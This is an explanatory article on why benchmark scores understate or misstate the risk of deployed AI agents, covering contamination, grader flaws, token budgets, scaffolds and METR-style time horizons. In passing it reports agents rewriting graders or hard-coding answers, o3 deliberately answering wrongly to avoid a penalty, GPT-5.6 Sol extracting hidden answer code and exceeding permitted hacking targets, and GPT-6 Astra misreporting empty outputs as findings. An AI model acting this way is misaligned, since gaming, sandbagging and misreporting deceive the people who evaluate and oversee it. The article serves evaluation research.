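# Measuring the risk of deployed AI beyond benchmark scores: reliability, cost, scale, tools and permissions

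## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and safety researchers read those scores as a measure of what the model can do. Besides answering questions, many models now browse the web, write and run code, and change records in other people's databases. A benchmark score for such a system measures how often it completed the test tasks under one set of conditions. The harm the system could do in use also depends on many other factors.

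### From tasks to a percentage

A model is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software called the scaffold turns the model into an agent. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and the scaffold carries it out and feeds back the result. The model then chooses again. The scaffold also supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and determines when the agent stops. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

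The worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Each agent worked inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) with a command line and a Python interpreter. The researchers told the agents they were solving cybersecurity tasks but did not explicitly say that this was an evaluation.

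A run ends when the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or spending. A grader then marks the submission. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual kinds of grader: a comparison with a stored answer, small programs that test the agent's code, or another language model acting as judge. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. If we treat the tasks as random draws from a larger pool, a pass rate $p$ over $n$ tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A score of 50% on 40 tasks therefore has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, not counting any error from flaws in the tasks themselves.

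The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models from 2025 and earlier on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. On some benchmarks, they tested the same model with different scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published computational research, a scaffold built for the task did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, limits and grader, though leaderboards usually print only the model's name beside it.

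### Capability, propensity, affordance and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. Propensity is how often it tends to do a thing. The two can move in opposite directions, and figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, show them doing so. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. OpenAI also gave both models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible, to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone who had only the capability scores would have ranked the two models the wrong way round for this particular danger. (A measured zero has limits of its own: no events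 in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

An affordance is something a model's surroundings let it do, such as reach the internet or write to a database. European Union rules on AI also use the term. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a mistake in a chat usually stays on the screen as text, while the same mistake by an agent in live software can delete a file or leak a password. The model and its error rate may be the same in both cases.

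Engineers and insurers use "risk" to mean the frequency of each kind of harm times its severity, summed over all kinds of harm: $R = \sum_i f_i s_i$. A benchmark score is at best one input to the frequency. Suppose an agent wipes a database in one run out of 10,000. At ten runs a day, this happens about once every three years. At a million runs a day, it happens about 100 times a day. The severity of each case depends on whether anyone kept backups and what else the agent could reach.

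Five properties of a deployment affect that sum. Reliability over a campaign, a long series of dependent steps towards one objective, determines whether an agent that can manage each step ever reaches the end. The cost of each success, including failed runs, determines who can afford to try and how often. The size of the fleet, all the copies of a model running at the same time, multiplies even rare behaviour. Access to tools determines which parts of the world the agent can reach. The agent's identity is the account or credential under which it acts. The privileges of that identity, meaning the actions it may take on other systems, limit how much one error can destroy.

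### Scores that run too high

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks from known flaws. When scores reach a benchmark's maximum, the benchmark is saturated and cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI also worried that the model might have encountered these historical flaws before. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain a benchmark's problems or their solutions, and the score then partly measures recall.

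OpenAI therefore built a new version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. It contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, spread over 13 Chrome releases. The agent has to use each flaw to run code of its choosing. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0%.

Contamination may not explain all of GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow a full attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The new test has 20 flaws, so each is worth five points. A comparison with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. Sol scored 78.5% on the original benchmark and 11.5% on the new one (5.5% under a stricter limit on the number of turns). GPT-6 Astra therefore did about a quarter better than Sol on the original benchmark, but more than three times as well on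 the new one. The saturated benchmark overstated how well both models could exploit unfamiliar flaws and hid most of the difference between them. GPT-6 Astra's 39% is still not reassuring, because during the test it also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the score counts only listed flaws.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, became less useful in a similar way. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests that the company audited rejected correct solutions, according to the benchmark's page at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (September 2026). Kirgis and colleagues report that agents could also find the fix they were supposed to write in the software's version history. They cite research in which maintainers would have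 rejected half of the solutions that passed. Such problems are common enough that Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks. Its latest batch, reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, rated one benchmark as verified, three as flawed and four as having too little information for a verdict.

Epoch AI has also tried the opposite approach, giving models the work its own staff do and marking the results by the standard it applies to staff. In October 2026 it set six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. It counts that as failure because an editor would have sent back every piece. Some mistakes were basic. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them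 so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the empty answers as an important finding about what those models can do.

The following month Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results.

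Two things limit how far this carries over to risk. First, the task set is skewed towards tasks that models fail, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in one try most of the time. Second, an employer's standard is the wrong one for some harms, since an attacker can use ugly code as long as it works, whereas an editor can't use a cluttered chart. The gap between benchmark and job is probably widest where quality is a matter of judgement and narrowest where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails, as is mostly the case with breaking into a computer.

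### What a pass or a fail hides

An agent may take thousands of actions in a run, but the grader records only whether it passed or failed. To learn how the agent got its result, someone has to read the log, the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and collected similar findings from other evaluators. Some agents passed without doing the task as set, either by rewriting the evaluation code to report success or by returning a hard-coded answer where the task called for a calculation. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on a web-research benchmark had come across its answers online.

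A log can also show harm that has no effect on the score. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card number while attempting the task. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about programming, where one agent can fail by making a syntax error and another by deleting a whole branch of the project's code. The pass rate omits these differences, which matter most for estimating risk.

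Their own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer-service clerk who must follow the airline's written policy while a second model plays the customer. They took 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids and counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, a difference that an airline comparing only the scores would have missed. Both models are old by now, and 13 tasks is a small number.

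One objection is that an agent that finds a shortcut has shown skill, even if the designers didn't intend it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little. That seems right for a company buying a programming assistant. The objection is stronger when the aim is to measure risk, because an agent that tampers with its own grader has shown an ability and a tendency that a safety team would want to know about, and neither appears in the score. A practical objection is that nobody can read millions of tokens by hand, so other language models have to do the reading, and they make errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a given behaviour in a finished log is much easier than producing the work, and they advise comparing a sample of the models' verdicts with those of human readers.

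### Scores that run too low

The same study found errors in 25 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks: nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds five times out of five. Averaged over 13 models, it was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 tasks without errors. This implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so they were nearly impossible to pass. The search for errors started from tasks that almost every agent failed, which makes it better at catching errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

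Grading errors have lowered scores on other benchmarks too. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict marking rule on CORE-Bench that lowered another model's score by 17%. Many benchmarks also count refusals as failures. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. Scoring those refusals as failures would have made the models look ignorant, although anyone who gets past the refusals may well be able to obtain the knowledge. A model can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

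The computer an agent runs on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Anthropic had noticed that its results did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of problems with the machines, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system enforced the limit less strictly.

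Anthropic ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no ceiling, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Machine failures fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no ceiling. The pass rate hardly changed between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no ceiling, the pass rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while machine failures fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let the agent solve problems it could not solve before. The total gain in pass rate from the strictest to the loosest configuration was 6 points (p < 0.01).

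For example, one task calls for fitting a statistical network, and some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but if it has little, it crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. A model that programs the mathematics from scratch avoids this crash and passes. Neither approach is wrong, so the memory setting can determine whether a model with a valid approach passes.

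The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the configurations match, and leading models are often closer together than that. For risk, the most a model can do matters more than its ranking, because a company or a criminal running an agent on their own machines doesn't have to keep the tester's limits on memory and time, or the small token budget that can lower a test score.

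## How much does a score depend on the computing budget?

A token budget limits how much text, counted in tokens, an agent may read and write on one task. Every tester has to set one, because tokens cost money and some agents would otherwise run for days. Reaching the limit counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer does, so a low score can mean that the model could not do the tasks or only that it ran out of tokens. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it.

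### The capability curve

Plotting success against tokens spent helps to tell these two explanations apart. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note for each run $i$ whether it solved the task ($s_i$ is 1 or 0) and the token count $\kappa_i$ at which it first did so. The height of the curve at $t$ tokens is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

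the share of the $N$ runs that had succeeded by then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where they work, calls this a capability curve. It can't fall, because a solved task stays solved. If it has gone flat by the time the test stops, more tokens would probably not have changed the score. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound, because some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens.

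In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that AI agents succeeded more often in hacking tests when they had larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, which helps explain why small budgets had seemed good enough.

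Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic token axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by a fixed factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a straight line on such a chart means the number of tokens needed grows exponentially with the score. If each doubling adds 4 points, raising the score from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times the tokens.

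METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, considers a single score good enough when the curve flattens early. It also warns that a curve taken from one long run is not the same as a set of separate runs at different budgets. People approach a problem differently when they expect to have a day than when they expect to have a week, and agents may too. The low-budget end of a capability curve may therefore understate what an agent could do if it were told from the start that it had few tokens. METR does not know how large this effect is.

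### One long run or many short ones

Testers can use a computing budget serially, on one long run in which the agent explores, checks its work and repairs its mistakes. They can also use it in parallel, on several independent runs, and keep any success. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. But somebody has to recognise the successful run, and each run needs enough tokens to finish the task. If a task takes five million tokens, ten runs of one million each will all fail.

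The better choice of agent can change during a session. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended, numerically scored problems, such as speeding up a program. They compared each agent's best attempt so far at different budgets and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

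Independent attempts provide a baseline for judging how much a larger computing budget helps. Suppose one side makes $n$ attempts and the other makes $m$, all drawn from the same distribution, and the side with the best attempt wins. Each of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability $n/(n+m)$, or odds of $n$ to $m$. These odds correspond to an Elo advantage of $400\log_{10}(n/m)$ points, so making ten times as many independent attempts gains 400 points on any task. An agent that learns from its own work should gain more than that.

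Several agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that in the pooled results, so starting a new run helped more than continuing an old one. On a puzzle about packing shapes, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. The strongest human contestants on a past programming-contest problem kept improving for days and overtook the agents. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR researchers, describes a similar pattern on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. A single run typically levelled off, but taking the best result from a growing number of runs kept raising the score.

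### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They also used hacking data that AISI had collected earlier from other models, up to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. All of these models have newer successors, so how the scores change with the computing budget now matters more than how high they are.

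The main experiment uses five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems. HealthBench Hard tests medical advice, which a grader marks against criteria written by doctors, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects. The hacking data come from 71 puzzles and The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the agent has to break into.

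Each run in the main experiment had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The limit was 50 million for the hacking puzzles and 100 million for The Last Ones. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. This compaction lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once, but the summary can leave out instructions. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but the run stopped if a second model judged three or more in a row to be equivalent.

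Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, feedback showed whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended with the first correct answer. The hacking data cover only the condition with feedback.

The table gives averages over the six models, with both conditions pooled. The "usual budget" is what published evaluations typically allow. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimated it as a range from limits on time or turns, and the gain is measured from the top of that range. The gain per tenfold increase is the measured gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

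| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Success with the limit spent on one run, or split over ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 66%, 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 67%, 70% |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 63%, 65% |
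| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 42%, 61% |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50%, 78% |

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only a few points, but the budget grew only from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, which is a small step on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. AISI's own summary of this research gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of the top of the usual range. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

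McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's slope between half the token limit and the full limit, and called anything below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens a plateau. By that definition, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the hacking puzzles were still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between the usual budget and the limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

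McFadyen and colleagues also examined what had improved between generations of models. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks (the five above and the hacking puzzles). They also solved such tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, and needed fewer tokens on four of the six. Progress came more from solving harder tasks and failing less often than from using fewer tokens, and a small computing budget can hide such progress.

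Splitting the token limit across ten runs helped on every benchmark, but by very different amounts. Ten short runs began to beat one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because an agent has to read and test a lot of code before it can fix anything. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

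HealthBench's jump from 50% to 78% probably overstates the benefit. A language model marks the answers, and its marks are noisy. In a check against two stronger models, about 17% of the marks were more than 0.2 too high on a scale that runs to 1, and about as many were too low. Such errors cancel out in an average, but not in pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten runs gets a high enough mark. With ten chances, at least one mark is likely to be too high, so McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out doesn't hold for this score.

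### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that agents need a larger token budget for longer tasks. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person takes. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which means that a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens.

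AISI's rules of thumb are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These figures rise faster than an exponent of 1 allows, which would mean growth in proportion to task length, so they are best read as very rough magnitudes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that a time horizon ten times as long goes with about 15 times the reasoning tokens, which is somewhat steeper than AISI's exponent. AISI notes that individual tasks scatter widely around its trend, and that it has checked only software and hacking.

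If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token limit cuts them off first. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has six tasks that take a person between half an hour and 16 hours. Model A uses 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, but it can't do tasks longer than 4 hours, however many tokens it uses. Model B uses 2 million per hour because it checks its work as it goes, but it can do all six tasks.

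| Task length | Tokens model A needs | Tokens model B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 million | 1 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 2 million |
| 2 hours | 2 million | 4 million |
| 4 hours | 4 million | 8 million |
| 8 hours | cannot do it | 16 million |
| 16 hours | cannot do it | 32 million |

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, A solves three tasks and B solves two. At 8 million, they each solve four. At 50 million, A still solves four and B solves all six. Anyone who saw only the first result would wrongly pick A as the more capable model and conclude that neither can do half a day's work. Complete reversals like this are probably uncommon, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets than older ones. The more common mistake is to conclude that two models are close when a larger budget would show a wide gap.

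The Last Ones is a real example of a long task that a small token budget cuts short. The agent has to steal protected data from a simulated company's internal database, which takes 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have made all of them appear unable to carry out the whole attack.

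Budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80% probability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model. Because newer models gained more from the larger budget, the trend over the past year's releases was about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the task length doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

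The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular tracking because it keeps results comparable, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The 2-hour figure is doubtful too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that even with that limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking tests. This is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon, unless the two analyses used different tasks or fitted the data differently. There is good evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

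### Other scaffolds and other models' answers

Spending more tokens can get more out of a model, and so can using a better scaffold, as Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons showed for older models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold.

Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model used three scaffolds: a plain loop of thinking and acting, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, the largest gap of any model. Starace had predicted smaller gaps for the strongest models. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only 6 points,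 so the effect seems to depend more on the model's maker than on its strength.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software defect, and it halves to 14 if those runs count as failures. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, since the plain loop had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty had missing runs. Even so, 14 points is more than many new models gain over their predecessors.

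A user can also put the same question to several models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and calculated the score from always choosing the right model for each question. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Choosing perfectly among the models raised the average to 88.8% and reduced errors by 54%, averaged over the benchmarks. With ten answers from every model and a perfect judge to pick the correct one, the average reached 95.2% and errors fell by 82%.

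The paper's subtitle says benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but that last figure measures the reduction in errors. For example, a fall in errors from 10% to 2% is an 80% reduction, but it raises the success rate only from 90% to 98%. The calculation also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The ten-answer version spent about $9.34 per question, against 17 cents for the best single model. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company whose business is sending each question to the most suitable model. The calculation comes close to real situations where a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests, because the judge is then nearly perfect and nearly free. On Terminal-Bench, the calculated success rate rose from 40.8% to 74.2%.

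### Where extra tokens help less

The HealthBench results are the clearest evidence that larger budgets don't help on every task. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. An agent that writes medical advice has no patient to observe and no test to run, so it learns little from rereading its answer. The explanation fits these results, although McFadyen and colleagues add that a limited grader or an unsuitable scaffold could also have flattened the HealthBench curve.

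More reasoning can make answers worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two small models were most accurate on competition mathematics problems with 12,000 tokens of reasoning and less accurate with more. These are older models with no tools, so the result is weak evidence about a current agent with a command line. A capability curve would not show the decline, because it counts a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards.

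*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found score plateaus among models from every period it examined. Newer models' scores generally peaked at larger budgets, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend over time. This partly conflicts with AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, which may be because the tasks differed. Ruiloba Portilla drew largely on question-and-answer benchmarks, while AISI saw the strongest effect in hacking, where an agent can keep probing a live system. His analysis also compares changing groups of top models, so it can't show how a single model's score changes as its budget grows.

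AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so average scores can rise while particular abilities get worse. An estimate of what a criminal could do with AI therefore needs to include older models that are still available, because one of them may be better at the task than the latest model.

The most serious doubt concerns feedback, because someone with a real question usually doesn't know the answer and so can't tell the agent whether it is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit raised success by 25.2 points when agents were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

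Even in the results without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored generously. They counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, although the agent had not been told which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

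The top of the curve therefore probably overstates what an agent would deliver for a hospital or a law firm, but it may be about right for an attacker. An agent can tell whether a stolen password works by trying it, and the attacker may need only one success among many failures. However, failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders, which limits how often an agent can try.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

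AISI judges whether a test has allowed enough tokens by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. It is also developing ways to predict results at high budgets from runs with lower budgets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps a test running where the estimates are still uncertain and stops it where they have settled. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposed that AI companies use curves of performance against computing in their frameworks for judging whether a model is dangerous.

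Most published scores can't be plotted on such a curve because their sources don't report the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, including research papers, leaderboards and company announcements, and 42 gave no token budget.

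## Can an agent stay reliable over a long campaign?

A larger token budget lets an agent work for longer, but this helps only if the agent stays on course. In a campaign, an early mistake can ruin days of later work. The risk depends on the length of the tasks an agent can finish and on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, with 50% as the main success rate. METR measures how long most of its tasks take people by timing paid professionals and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The times for the other tasks are estimates. The suite that METR used until late 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Each agent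 usually tries each task six or eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a fail.

METR (2026) fits a curve to these results. For a task of length $t$, the predicted probability of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

At $t=h$ this equals one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls with length. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

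$$T_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings of time horizons. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a contractor's time on a first attempt than to an employee's time on daily work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, and agents do worse on messier work. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task because each repair exposes new problems, whereas a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task because they don't depend on each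 other.

### Twelve hours, 270 hours or a working week

These figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

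Small choices in the analysis also change the estimate. When METR left out tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Noise in the human times probably makes the longest horizons look too long, and METR's rough correction for it lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25% to 40%.

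Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond that point. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long.

Cheating made the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol hard to estimate when METR (2026) tested the model in June. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such runs as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

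In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

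Agents do much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. An agent with a one-week horizon on METR's terms should do far better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

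That criticism seems right for office work but weaker for hacking, where agents can check their results more easily. Results also varied by the kind of work within OpenAI, where agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### One success or every success

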